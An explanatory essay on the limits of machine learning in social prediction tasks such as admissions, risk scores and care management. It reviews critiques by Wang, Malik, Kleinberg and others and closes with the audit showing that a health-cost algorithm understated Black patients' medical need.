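# The limitations of machine learning applied to social goals, and how they bear on prediction tasks

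## How a social goal becomes a prediction task

Machine learning is a set of methods for finding patterns in past records and using them to predict outcomes that are not yet known. Institutions increasingly apply it to people. Courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing, hospitals to identify patients who are about to fall dangerously ill, schools to predict which pupils will drop out, and lenders to predict who will repay. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of Americans live in jurisdictions that use such risk scores to inform decisions about defendants.

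*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "predictive optimization" for using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about them based on those predictions. The definition excludes traffic forecasts, because they concern routes rather than individuals, and software that applies a written benefits rule, because the rule isn't learned from data. Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 likely examples.

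The underlying idea is old. The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins with the astronomer Edmund Halley, who in 1693 used birth and death records from the city of Breslau to make a table of how many people were alive at each age. The English crown was then selling annuities, which pay a yearly sum for life, at fourteen times the yearly payment. This price was too low for young buyers and too high for old ones. Halley had no theory of why people die when they do, but his table gave the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, which was enough to set a fairer price.

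### From a goal to a score

A college with more applicants than places wants to admit students who will do well. Doing well is the construct, meaning the thing the decision-maker cares about, but no column in the college's files records it. To use machine learning, the college needs a target variable, or target, which is a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct and that a model can learn to predict. First-year grade point average (GPA) is the obvious candidate because the college has it for nearly every past student, it is a single number, and it is available within a year.

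The choice of prediction target strongly affects which applicants a college favours. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, points out that ranking applicants by predicted GPA favours those who will take easy classes and ignores what admissions officers also look for, such as varied interests, leadership or need. In a traditional admissions process, staff argue over which criteria should count and how much. When a college uses prediction instead, most of the argument is about which target to choose, and the weights are then determined from the data. The college could combine several goals into one target, but such combinations quickly become unwieldy and are seldom debated much.

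Next the college gathers data, with one row per past student. Each row holds what the college knew when the student applied (school grades, test scores, courses taken) and the GPA the student went on to earn. A learning algorithm then searches for a formula that predicts GPA from the application data as closely as possible, commonly by minimizing the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual GPAs.

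With unlimited records, the college would hardly need an algorithm, because it could average the grades of every past student whose application matched the new one. But the number of possible applications grows exponentially with the number of items on the form, as the same textbook's chapter *Classification* points out. Most combinations have never turned up, so the formula estimates grades for those. If the target is a yes-or-no outcome, the same procedure yields a risk score. A score of 0.3 means that about 30% of similar people in the records had the outcome.

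A model can fit old records closely and still fail on new ones, so developers train it on part of the data and test it on the rest. This test only measures how well the model predicts cases it has not seen from the same source as the training data.

The training data come from students the college admitted in the past, because rejected applicants have no first-year grades. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for people whom an earlier decision let through. Suppose officers used to admit applicants with weak school grades only when a superb essay or reference made up for them. Those students may have done fine, and a model given school grades but not essays or references will learn that weak grades are fairly harmless, which is false for applicants as a whole.

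### From a score to a decision

A score of 0.3 decides nothing. Someone has to say what happens at 0.3, and there are two usual ways of doing it.

To act on a predicted risk, an institution needs a threshold above which it acts. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that missing a case does four times as much harm as a false alarm. Flagging a person whose risk is *p* does 1 unit of harm if the outcome would not have occurred, which has probability 1 − *p*. Leaving the person alone does 4 units if it would have, which has probability *p*. Flagging therefore does less expected harm when 4*p* exceeds 1 − *p*, that is, when the risk is above 20%. If both errors did equal harm, the threshold would be 50%. Hardt and Recht prove the general version. The data don't determine how harmful each error is. A college, for example, has to decide for itself how bad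 it is to turn away a student who would have thrived, compared with admitting one who struggles.

The other way is for the college to rank applicants by predicted GPA and admit from the top until the places run out, so capacity sets the cut-off. Admission then also depends on the other applicants' scores, so an application that succeeds one year could fail the next. Moon and Guha (2026) observe in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that public agencies increasingly use ranking tools like this to allocate scarce services.

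The intended benefit is to admit a class that earns better grades while spending less staff time on selection. A model's good scores alone do not establish that decisions based on it will have these effects. The mathematics of classification assumes that acting on a prediction does not change the outcome. *Classification* gives an example where this assumption fails, in which a school predicts that a student will drop out and steps in to help, and the student stays.

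### Measuring how good the predictions are

Suppose the college counts a first-year GPA of 3.7 or more as doing well, and tests its model on 1,000 past students whose records it held back from training. Of these students, 100 did well. The model predicts that 150 did, and it is right about 60 of them.

| | Did well | Did not do well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Model passes over | 40 | 810 | 850 |
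| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of picks that are right, here 60 of 150, or 40%. Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the model picks, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model picks, here 90 of 900, or 10%. The arithmetic is the same for bad outcomes, such as dropping out or being arrested.

A model can wrongly pick only one in ten of the people without the outcome and still be wrong about most of its picks if the base rate, the share of a population that has the outcome, is low. Here the base rate is 10%, so 900 of the 1,000 students did not do well. The model wrongly picks a tenth of them, or 90 students, and correctly picks 60. If only 10 of the 1,000 had done well, the same recall and false positive rate would give 6 right picks and 99 wrong ones, a precision below 6%.

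Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, doesn't show this. The model gets 60 + 810 = 870 cases right, or 87%. A useless rule that picks nobody gets 90%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.48. It is low if either one is low. Picking all 1,000 students would give perfect recall but 10% precision, for an F1 of 0.18.

When the college moves from old records to new applicants, it can no longer fill in the second row of the table, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. It can still calculate precision a year later from the grades of those it admitted, but not recall or the false positive rate, which depend on the missing row.

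All these figures are calculated at a single cut-off. Lowering it raises both recall and the false positive rate. Plotting these two rates against each other for every possible cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the model's performance across all cut-offs. The AUC equals the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

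*Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024) compares ways to rank applicants to Danish universities. Ranking by school grades and choice of programme reached an AUC of at most 64.6%, which means it placed a random student who graduates above a random one who does not about 65 times in 100. Logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, added 4.1 percentage points when it used fuller academic records. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, added only 1.1 more, so most of the gain came from fitting any formula to the data.

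Hardt and Recht advise scepticism about AUC, the area under the ROC curve. They draw two curves with the same area, but if the false positive rate has to stay below 10%, one model finds up to 80% of the people with the outcome and the other only 50%. An institution that can act on only a few cases needs to know which of the two models it has.

AUC also depends only on how the scores rank people. If the scores are calibrated, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk have the outcome. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged but break calibration, because about 60% of the people given a 30% risk would then have the outcome. Calibration does not guarantee that a model is useful either. A model that gives all 1,000 students the base rate of 10% is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between them.

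When the target is a number, like GPA itself, the usual measure of accuracy is R-squared, the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. Guessing the average for everyone scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies in which a formula predicted students' grades, and found an average correlation of 0.58 between predicted and actual grades. Squaring that gives an R-squared of about 0.34, which leaves roughly two thirds of the variation in grades unexplained.

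### What prediction replaces, and why institutions want it

Institutions chose people long before they had models, mostly by fixed rules or human judgment. A college might admit everyone with a test score above a cutoff and at least one extracurricular activity, or it might have admissions officers read and judge each file. Software can automate either method without predicting anyone's future, by applying the written rule or by learning to copy the officers' past decisions.

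*After mass AI college-cheating freakout* (Gecker, 2025) describes Virginia Tech's essay reader, a model trained on past applicants' essays and the university's scoring rubric. It replaces one of two human readers, and a second person steps in if the model's score and the remaining reader's differ by more than two points out of twelve. The model estimates the score a human reader would give. Training on readers' scores gives it no data on how applicants will fare at university, which is a separate question.

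Admission by predicted GPA is still more of a teaching example than common practice. When the College Board surveyed American colleges about the 2024–25 admissions cycle, 88% said they used holistic review, meaning an overall judgment of the file, for at least some applicants, 38% used a formula for some, and 35% offered automatic or guaranteed admission. Only 13% used AI for statistical analysis of enrollment, and fewer than 5% used it to review written materials. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures, which are rough because only 345 of the about 2,800 colleges approached responded.

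An institution might use AI to read application essays for consistency and to reduce labor costs. "The AI does not get tired," Virginia Tech's head of enrollment told Gecker. The university had 57,622 applicants in a year, each with four short essays, and a reader takes about two minutes per essay. Reading every essay once would take about 7,700 hours, close to the 8,000 the university expects to save. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) links the wider trend to pressure on college funding.

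But a fixed rule can also be consistent and save money. A coach could consistently pick runners by the colour of their shoes. With prediction, there is also supposed to be a reason for each criterion, because it counts only as far as it helps to forecast the target. Hand-written rules are often not held to that standard. In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, Johnson and Zhang (2022) compared such rules with predictive models in American social policy. They found, as *When is automated decision making legitimate?* recounts, that housing authorities rank veterans above households with especially heavy rents and seldom explain why, though helping those households seems closer to the purpose of housing aid.

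There is better evidence against unaided human judgment. Kuncel and colleagues gathered 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a formula predicted the same outcome. In nearly every comparison, the experts had at least as much information as the formula. The formulas' predictions correlated 0.58 with grades and 0.44 with job performance, compared with 0.48 and 0.28 for the experts'. Experts collect information well but combine it poorly, because they weigh the same facts differently from one candidate to the next. Earlier research found that even a formula built to imitate an expert's own habits predicts better than the expert.

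The advantage shrank to 0.47 against 0.46 for academic outcomes other than grades, and it vanished for two of the outcomes studied under the strictest statistical correction. Many of the winning formulas were also simple averages that a person could calculate by hand. The studies are therefore strong evidence for combining information by a fixed formula, but much weaker evidence for machine learning in particular. Wang and colleagues, who raise seven objections to predictive optimization, note that well-designed hand formulas match machine learning on a range of tasks.

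Institutions also want decisions that people will accept, and impersonal scores can help. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked a nationally representative sample of American parents how a school should allocate scarce tutoring. Parents rated a predictive algorithm fairer than counselors' judgment, parents' requests, fixed rules or a lottery. After being told of a way the algorithm was biased against disadvantaged students, most of the parents who had preferred it turned against its use.

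## The categories of limitation and the tasks they cover

Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to predictive optimization, one of which is the kind of bias that turned those parents against the algorithm. They illustrate the dangers with an invented state, West Dakota, which abolishes its minimum driving age. Anyone can get a licence by passing a driving test and having a low enough predicted risk of an accident in the next year. Accidents fall at first. But the training data include nobody under 16, and because accidents are rare, the developers used speeding violations as a stand-in. Wealth and neighbourhood turn out to predict risk, so some families move to richer areas. Teenagers who pass start to see themselves as safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail can appeal, but nobody can tell them what counted against them.

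Wang and colleagues identified their objections by going through the steps of building and using such a system. They expect the problems to recur because every developer has to take these steps.

1. Deciding to act on a prediction opens a prediction-intervention gap, because an accurate prediction need not lead to a decision that improves the outcome. A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, and tutoring won't change that. The decision can also alter the outcome, as when a lender charges a risky borrower more and so makes default likelier.
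2. Choosing what to predict brings target-construct mismatch. A company that hires salespeople by predicted sales ignores whether they are polite to customers, which affects its sales in the long run.
3. Gathering data brings distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the people the model is used on. One model learned that asthma patients had a low risk of returning to hospital. Their risk was low because hospitals tended to put them in intensive care, so the records don't reveal how they would fare without it.
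4. Fitting the model runs into limits to prediction. Developers see only part of people's lives, and some crimes are spur-of-the-moment acts that nobody could foresee.
5. Comparing errors between social groups reveals disparate performance. If two groups have different base rates, a calibrated model cannot in general give both the same false positive rate. More data won't remove this conflict, so someone has to choose which kind of equality to give up.
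6. Running the system creates a need for contestability. People must be able to see the data about them, learn why they got a decision and have someone review it. Providing all this uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.
7. Once people know what the system rewards, Goodhart's law applies. An American proposal would have allocated donor kidneys by predicted years of life after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting one, which weakened the incentive to look after their kidneys. This was one reason for its rejection.

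### A matrix with no empty cells

Wang and colleagues used the 387 documents they had collected to check the objections against real systems. These included the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", papers from a large machine learning conference, and contests and datasets on Kaggle, a data science website. They picked eight of the 47 candidate systems, choosing ones that many institutions use and whose decisions greatly affect people's lives. They considered only systems still in use that had enough documentation. The eight predict pretrial risk, child maltreatment, job performance, school dropout, creditworthiness, suicide, medical risk and life insurance risk.

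Wang and colleagues assessed eight systems against seven objections, which makes a matrix of 56 cells. They marked a cell as concrete evidence if earlier research had shown the problem in that system. They marked it as partial evidence if research had examined the problem in a closely related system, or if they could make their own argument that it applied. In their draft of February 2023, 22 cells are concrete and the other 34 are partial. Two much-studied systems, the COMPAS risk score for defendants and Allegheny County's child-welfare tool, account for 12 of the 22 concrete cells, while Velogica, the life insurance tool, has none.

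The full matrix gives weaker support than Wang and colleagues claim for their view that the objections apply across predictive optimization. They wrote the objections, chose the systems and graded the cells themselves, and a plausible argument was enough for a partial mark, so it's hard to see how any cell could have stayed empty. The marks also don't measure how bad a problem is. Nearly every target differs somewhat from its construct, and a trivial difference could get the same mark as a serious one. The matrix also has no comparison group. Human judges and hand-written benefit rules can treat some groups worse and be hard to appeal against too, so a matrix for them might be nearly as full.

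On the other hand, leaving out abandoned systems removed some of the worst failures from the sample, and the objections rest on reasoning about the modelling steps as well as on the matrix. It makes most sense to read the matrix as 22 documented problems and 34 suspicions worth checking. Wang and colleagues reject this reading of the partial marks, which they attribute to secretive developers and a lack of research. Those factors may explain why evidence is missing, but they don't show that the suspected problems exist.

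Wang and colleagues softened their thesis between the draft and the version published in 2024. In the draft, they argued that their objections make predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the published abstract, they wrote that the objections "cause it to fail on its own terms", a claim they had already made in the draft's introduction. Whether a system delivers the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise is much easier to test than whether an institution may legitimately use this kind of power over people. Both versions place the burden of proof on developers, and the project's website still describes such systems as "illegitimate by default".

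### Four choices that limit each other

*A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (Malik, 2020) begins earlier than Wang and colleagues, whose starting point is a developer who has already decided to predict something. It starts with four choices that lead to machine learning: to quantify a subject instead of studying it qualitatively, to model it with probabilities, to predict it instead of explaining it, and to trust cross-validation. Cross-validation is the usual test on held-back records, typically repeated with a different part held back each time.

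Each choice limits everything after it. A good test result means only that the model predicts its target well, so testing against that target can't reveal whether the target is a poor measure of what matters.

Quantifying limits an analysis to what someone has measured. Malik quotes a researcher whose granddaughter's hospital records held her weight, height and health scores but nothing about what her birth meant to the family. Such an omission hardly matters to someone studying trends in infant health, but it is a serious problem when the unmeasured part is the goal itself, as with creditworthiness or having learned something.

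Modelling with probabilities means working with averages. A model represents the world as a table of cases and their properties, and its prediction for one person is an average over similar people. More data allow smaller groups, but once a group contains one person, the model can only repeat that person's record. Malik gives the example of the US Air Force, which designed its seats for the average pilot, discovered that no pilot matched the averages, and solved the problem with adjustable seats.

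Choosing prediction over explanation means settling for correlations. In the late 1970s the statistician Leo Breiman showed a group of Colorado judges a decision tree, a flowchart that predicted how long criminal cases would take. One branch split off District N, where cases took longer. Breiman later heard a judge say that the people in District N had been dragging their feet. Malik objects that the tree could not show this. District N might have had fewer resources, in which case the district would predict delay just as well. Judges who wanted to shorten delays needed to know the cause.

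Cross-validation can be misleading because records are often related to each other. Suppose a school has four yearly records for each of 100 past pupils. Each record includes the pupil's birth date, address and whether they eventually dropped out. Half of them did, and nothing else in the records has any bearing on who did. The school trains a model on 300 records picked at random and tests it on the other 100. More than 98% of the test records belong to a pupil who also has a record in the training data, so a flexible model can match the birth date and address and repeat the outcome. It will be right about 99% of the time in the test and 50% of the time with new pupils.

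The remedy is to keep all of a pupil's records in either the training set or the test set. Malik cites research on recognizing people's physical activities in which accuracy fell from over 95% to about 78% when the researchers kept each person's records together in this way.

The general reason is a piece of algebra. If *Y* is the outcome and *Ŷ* the prediction, the average squared error is

Var(*Y*) + Var(*Ŷ*) + bias² − 2 Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*).

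Here Var is the variance, bias is the difference between the average prediction and the average outcome, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if predictions tend to be high when outcomes are high. The formula treats the training data as random too, so the covariance reflects what the outcome shares with that data. For a new case that is independent of the training records, the covariance is zero. If test records are related to training records, it is usually positive, and the test understates the error by twice the covariance. Malik simulated data in which every pair of records had a correlation of 0.5 and each outcome had a variance of 1. The covariance was therefore 0.5, and the test should have understated the error by 1. The average error was 0.607 in the test and 1.606 on new data, a difference of 0.999.

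No way of splitting the data would have fixed that simulation. The same problem would arise if a school's records all came from one recession, which would affect pupils in the training and test sets alike. Measuring the recession's effect would require records of pupils from other years.

The limitations Malik describes apply to machine learning used alone, and qualitative research, causal analysis or an experiment can each make up for some of them. Malik doesn't conclude that people should avoid machine learning.

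### Where other lists agree and what they leave out

In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) sort problems by source because different sources need different remedies. They imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague whose model rates women as worse job candidates also collects more data, but nothing changes. His model had learned from human ratings of candidates instead of their actual qualifications, so more of the same ratings could not help.

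Their six sources of bias are historical bias (accurate data about an unjust world), representation bias (too few examples of some group), measurement bias (poor stand-ins for what matters), aggregation bias (one model for groups that need different ones), evaluation bias (unsuitable tests) and deployment bias (inappropriate use of the finished system).

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five traps for researchers who try to make algorithms fair. The framing trap is studying the algorithm without the people around it. A developer may guarantee that a risk score keeps racial disparity below some level, but the guarantee fails if judges follow the score only some of the time. The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting it was not designed for, and the formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning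 of fairness. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. The solutionism trap is assuming that the best answer must involve technology.

All four lists include the danger of using a model on people or places unlike those in its data. Wang and colleagues, Malik, and Suresh and Guttag also treat poor proxies as a central problem. Selbst and colleagues mention them only in passing, when they ask whether "failure to appear" in court really measures poverty.

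The omissions are more useful to someone checking a system. Suresh and Guttag have no category for outcomes that nobody can predict well, or for people's ability to appeal. Selbst and colleagues discuss contestability, but they mean a society's ability to keep arguing over what fairness is, not a rejected applicant's ability to get a hearing. Wang and colleagues have no separate category for misleading tests, although a developer can overstate a model's accuracy before any distribution shift occurs. They also say little about staff who misread or ignore a score, and they deliberately leave out objections to the institution itself, such as calls to overhaul criminal justice.

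### Which problems arise in which tasks

Wang and colleagues think their objections either apply only to predictive optimization or apply differently there than elsewhere. Besides traffic forecasts, their definition excludes crime maps, which don't lead to decisions about individuals, and essay graders, which copy past human judgments instead of predicting the future. If the definition correctly identified where the objections apply, most of them should not apply to these three applications.

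Many of these limitations don't apply to traffic forecasts. Journey time is almost exactly what a driver wants to know, and the map app can record it. A driver who distrusts the forecast can ignore it, so nobody needs an appeals process. But no model can foresee a crash that happens ten minutes from now, and one trained on ordinary weeks may do badly in a snowstorm. Drivers' reactions can also make a forecast wrong. If a thousand drivers follow the same advice to take a quiet side street, they will fill it.

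Most of these limitations apply to automated essay grading. A human grader's score is an imperfect measure of writing ability, graders disagree with each other, and a model trained on their scores learns any bias they share. A new essay question can cause distribution shift. Candidates can learn which features earn marks and supply them without writing any better, and a candidate with an unfair grade needs some way to dispute it. Only the prediction-intervention gap doesn't clearly apply, because a grade just describes an essay, but it does apply when a university uses the grades to decide whom to admit.

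Crime maps, which forecast where crime will occur so that police can patrol there, are the hardest case. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that, because the maps forecast places rather than individual behavior, any conflict with respect for individual agency is "indirect and limited". This is true of the forecast but not of its consequences. The maps are based on recorded crime, and police record more crime where they patrol more, so the next map may lead them back to the same streets. Patrols may prevent crime in some places but only displace it from others. A resident stopped because of the map also has no personal score to dispute, so the stop is harder to contest than a decision based on an individual prediction.

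So the definition is a poor guide to which tasks have these problems. Limits to prediction, distribution shift and misleading tests can arise in any prediction task, including those that have nothing to do with people. Target-construct mismatch and disparate performance are almost as widespread, but each requires a further condition. Goodhart's law applies only when people react. Contestability matters only when a decision affects a person. The prediction-intervention gap requires a decision, though not necessarily one about a person. For example, a water company that replaces the pipes most likely to burst still needs to know which bursts would do the most damage.

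| Category | Condition that produces it | Tasks free of it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits to prediction | The outcome depends on chance or on facts missing from the data | Timing eclipses |
| Distribution shift | New cases differ from the training data | Sorting the rest of an archive after training on a random sample of it |
| Misleading tests | Test records are related to training records | Any task with a test on new, independently collected cases |
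| Target-construct mismatch | Nobody records the thing that matters | Forecasting rainfall or journey times |
| Disparate performance | Groups differ in base rates or in how well the data describe them | Forecasting the level of a single river |
| Prediction-intervention gap | Someone acts on the prediction, and the benefit depends on more than the predicted outcome | Deciding whether to carry an umbrella |
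| Goodhart's law | People gain from a favourable prediction and can change the data behind it | Forecasting the weather |
| Lack of contestability | A decision affects a person who cannot challenge it | Forecasting the weather or a journey time |

### When a prediction is enough

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) defend the value of prediction by comparing two policymakers. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. He needs to know only the chance of rain, because the umbrella won't affect the weather. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many public decisions are like the umbrella decision, and that economists neglect them because they concentrate on cause and effect.

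They put the distinction into a formula. Let *X* be the action, *Y* the outcome and *π* the payoff, meaning how well things turn out for the decision-maker. The effect of a little more *X* on the payoff is

d*π*/d*X* = ∂*π*/∂*X* + (∂*π*/∂*Y*)(∂*Y*/∂*X*).

The term ∂*π*/∂*X* is the direct value of the action for a given outcome. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, so estimating this term requires a prediction of *Y*. The factor ∂*Y*/∂*X* is the action's effect on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. This factor is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, so deciding whether to carry one requires only the prediction. A rain dance has no direct value, so deciding whether to do one requires causal evidence that it brings rain.

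Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement, which about 500,000 Americans on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, have each year. An operation costs about $15,000, and the benefits come only after months of painful recovery, so a patient who dies within a year gains little from it. The researchers trained a model on two thirds of 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010 and tested it on the rest. The model used 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out the first month because the operation itself might have caused those deaths.

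Only 4.2% of all the patients died in that period, but among the 1% whom the model rated riskiest, 56% died according to the article's text and 43.5% according to its table. Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to eligible patients at medium risk who had not had one. This would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for patients who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

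Wang and colleagues reply that such problems are rare, and that they have found none in which the best intervention does not require causal analysis. They object that the model in the surgery example predicts who will die but not who will benefit. Two patients with the same risk may recover at different speeds, suffer different complications or value pain relief differently, and nobody asks them about their preferences. For every futile operation avoided, nearly four patients who would have lived have to wait. Wang and colleagues add that their objection is weaker if the plan is to reallocate only the riskiest 1% of operations.

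Malik doubts several of the shorter examples that Kleinberg and colleagues list. One is predicting which restaurants need a health inspection, but restaurants could adjust their hygiene to how the city directs its inspectors. Another is predicting which teachers will add the most value, which usually means raising test scores, an unreliable measure of learning. Malik's own example is using genetic patterns to decide which breast cancer patients should have chemotherapy. Even in that case, researchers needed an experiment to establish that doctors should use the prediction as a second check after a clinical assessment.

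Both sides claim too much. Kleinberg and colleagues are right that some decisions need no estimate of the action's effect on the predicted outcome. Hip replacement comes close, since it probably has little effect on whether a patient dies of something else that year. But their formula assumes that the payoff is known, and in medicine it seldom is. They checked whether high-risk patients had more to gain, and found that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk. That is some evidence of similar need, but it doesn't measure how much the surgery helped. Their claim that such problems are common rests on a handful of examples, and they don't show for each one that the action has no effect on the predicted outcome.

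A decision only has to be better than the present one to be worth making, so Wang and colleagues ask too much when they ask for the best intervention. A surgeon who learns that a patient will probably die within the year has a good reason to discuss waiting, even without knowing exactly how much the operation would help. And if the number of operations is fixed, counting only the people who have to wait leaves out those who get surgery in their place.

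The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a later study of bail, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found large potential gains from prediction. They also concluded that realizing its value requires a clear link between predictions and decisions, a well-specified payoff and unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions. These requirements are close to what their critics ask for.

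Even when a prediction is enough, it need not be about individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) builds on a simple mathematical model of aid by Shirali and colleagues, who compared choosing individuals to receive aid with choosing whole groups. Choosing individuals did better only when inequality between groups was low and the budget was large. In that model, an agency with little money and very unequal districts should choose districts rather than use predictions about individuals.

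## Health care spending used as a stand-in for health need

American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, they apply such software to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited one of the most widely used products, which Wang and colleagues identify as Optum's ImpactPro.

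Finding the patients who would benefit most requires estimating treatment effects, or how much joining the programme would change each patient's health. The developers avoided estimating these effects by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. They then used the next year's medical spending as the target, a stand-in for the construct of health need.

There were good reasons to choose cost. Sicker patients usually cost more, insurers already record every payment, and the programmes exist partly to save money. Predicting cost was also normal practice in the industry. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

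### What the audit found

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

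At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure probably overstates what a better score could achieve, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, which no hospital could know in advance, and never brought in a sicker white patient from below the cut-off.

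The predictions of cost were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues found that less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more to emergency visits and dialysis.

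Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and that distrust and doctors' biases also play a part. In a randomized trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments, but they did little to correct the score's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from each score band at that band's actual enrolment rate.

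### Why a more accurate model would not help

A simple formula shows how accurate cost predictions can still understate one group's needs. Let *N* be a patient's need, and let *A* be access, the share of needed care that the patient actually gets. Cost is then

*C* = *N* × *A*.

Suppose two groups each have ten patients, with needs from 1 to 10, and each unit of need costs $1,000 to treat in full. The first group gets all the care it needs, and the second gets 70% of it. A programme enrols everyone whose predicted cost is at least $7,000. In the first group, the patients with needs of 7, 8, 9 and 10 qualify. In the second group, only the patient with a need of 10 qualifies, at exactly $7,000, because the patients with needs of 7, 8 and 9 will cost $4,900, $5,600 and $6,300.

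The cost predictions in this example are perfect, so a better algorithm could not fix the problem. If the number of chronic conditions measured need exactly, the difference that Obermeyer and colleagues found at the 97th percentile would correspond to Black patients having about 79% (3.8 ÷ 4.8) of the access to care that white patients have.

Adding data can even make the scores worse at ranking patients by need. Suppose a model has data on each patient's need but not on their access to care. Its best guess of the cost is then 85% of the full price for everyone, which ranks patients correctly by need. If the developers add postcodes, and these reveal who has poor access, the cost predictions improve but the second group's scores fall. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the care-management case to study which risk factors to include when the target is flawed.

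### How to test a stand-in

Social scientists often have to measure things they can't observe, such as intelligence or social status. Construct validity is their term for how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this idea to the study of algorithms. It treats validity as a matter of degree and divides it into seven aspects, which the table applies to cost as a measure of need. The entries on convergent and hypothesis validity follow from Obermeyer and colleagues' figures, and the rest are based on Jacobs and Wallach's discussion.

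| Aspect of validity | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Yes, sicker patients usually cost more |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, cost also depends on access |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same construct? | Broadly, since cost and illness are highly correlated |
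| Discriminant | Does it avoid measuring something else? | No, it varies with race among equally ill patients |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Only partly, since patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already believe about the construct? | Weakly, since Black patients cost 12% more on average but had 58% more chronic conditions |
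| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Healthier white patients get help before sicker Black ones |

Cost seems a reasonable measure of health need under the most casual checks, which may be why so many developers accepted it. Comparing Black patients' share of enrolment with their share of the population wouldn't have exposed the problem either. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a warning sign that 18% of the patients identified for the programme were Black, but Black patients made up only 12% of the sample, so the 18% is low only relative to how ill they were.

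*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* is more pessimistic about validity testing. It argues that a conventional evaluation would have cleared the model, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. That is true if the construct is use, but several of the checks in the table fail if it is need. The result therefore depends on what the developers said they wanted to measure, so they have to say it first. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, advises developers to describe the ideal target before they work with any data.

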